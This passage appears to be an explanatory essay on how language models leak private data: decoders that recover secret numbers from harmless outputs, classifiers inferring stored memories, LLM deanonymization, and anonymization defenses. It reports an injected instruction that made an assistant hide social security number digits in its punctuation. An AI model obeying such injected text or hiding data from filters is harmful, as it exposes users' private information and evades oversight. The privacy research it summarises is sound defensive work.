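A secret in a model's context can affect even unrelated text. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues put a random number in the context windows of eight commercial models and told the models to keep it secret. All eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers then gave them harmless tasks, such as writing lists of numbers, and trained a small model to work out the secret from the results.

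The attack recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, it recovered all four digits 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With eight-digit secrets, it got 41% of the individual digits right on Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. Two of the eight models tested, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked much less. These are the best results from many combinations of task and decoding method, so an attacker who picked one combination in advance might do worse.

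Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is that the models avoid the protected number. Suppose the secret is 47 and a model picks evenly from the other 99 two-digit combinations. After a thousand picks, every other combination will almost certainly have appeared, so the missing one is the secret. Real models produce some numbers more often than others, which is why the researchers needed a trained decoder. Hu and colleagues recovered "forgotten" postcodes in a similar way, because unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

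When the context contained several numbers, the decoder could recover only the one that the model had been told to protect. Stronger instructions sometimes made the number easier to recover. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5.4% of digits right when the instruction was one short line and 64.3% when it was a long, emphatic policy. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily with every wording.

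This experiment's findings didn't depend on whose number it was, so they apply to third parties better than those of *InferPriv* do. The clinic would create similar conditions if it wrote Mara's home number into a rule and told the model never to reveal it, whereas a general rule against giving out home numbers wouldn't single hers out.

An attacker would still need to know which model the clinic uses and how many digits the secret has, and collect thousands of replies from that model to train a decoder. The same decoder could then work against other products built on the model. Open-ended writing tasks leaked almost nothing, and a clinic's assistant has no reason to write lists of random numbers, so the clinic can block requests for them.

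Fairoze and colleagues also tested ordinary messages, using 15 memories from one invented user's profile. A trained classifier predicted from Claude Opus 4.6's replies whether each memory had been in the context window. It flagged 63.8% of the memories that had been there and 31.9% of those that hadn't. A judge model that looked for the memory in the text flagged 8.2% and 2.4%, respectively. Someone who relied on the classifier to find out about an illness would still often be wrong. The profile described the user, and nobody has yet run this test on facts about a user's relatives or colleagues.

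In a more aggressive attack, an injected instruction made an assistant hide the digits of a US social security number in its punctuation. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple filter would have caught nearly all of the Claude trials, because Claude also wrote out the number openly in 69 of them, while Gemini never wrote it out openly.

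### Identifying people from clues

Sometimes an assistant can work out a fact it has no record of. Suppose Mara, a nurse, writes anonymously on a patients' forum about chemotherapy, night shifts and the choir she used to run. A colleague pastes the post into an assistant with web search and asks who wrote it. Her clinic's website lists its nurses, and an old flyer names the choir's leader, so the assistant can identify Mara as the author. No existing document links her name to the illness, so there is no stored fact to delete, filter or lock away.

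Writing style can narrow the search even without such details. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan and colleagues compared samples of writing with blogs by 100,000 authors and picked the right author more than 20% of the time. Language models can also use what people write about. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues had models guess details such as location, income and sex from Reddit comments, and the best model was right about 85% of the time.

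*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies people rather than just guessing details about them. It extracts clues from an anonymous account, searches for people who fit and has a language model compare the best candidates. In tests that included linking accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, it found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right. The best method without a language model found almost none. The other 10% of the system's proposed matches attributed posts to people who hadn't written them.

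People can make their own posts harder to trace. In *Large Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025), Staab and colleagues have one model guess personal details from a text and another rewrite the passages that revealed them. This protected writers better than commercial tools that mask names and other identifiers, though it can't help with posts that other people have already copied. Huang and colleagues suggest using the same method on an assistant's messages before it sends them.

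A provider can train its model to decline when someone asks who wrote an anonymous post. To reveal nothing, the model has to decline every such request, even when it can't identify the author. If it says "I don't know" when it has no candidate and refuses when it does, the colleague can paste in the post, suggest Mara's name and learn from the refusal that the clues fit her. But a blanket refusal also turns away a historian studying an unsigned pamphlet and a woman trying to find out who is sending her threats, and it doesn't stop the colleague from downloading an open model that doesn't refuse.
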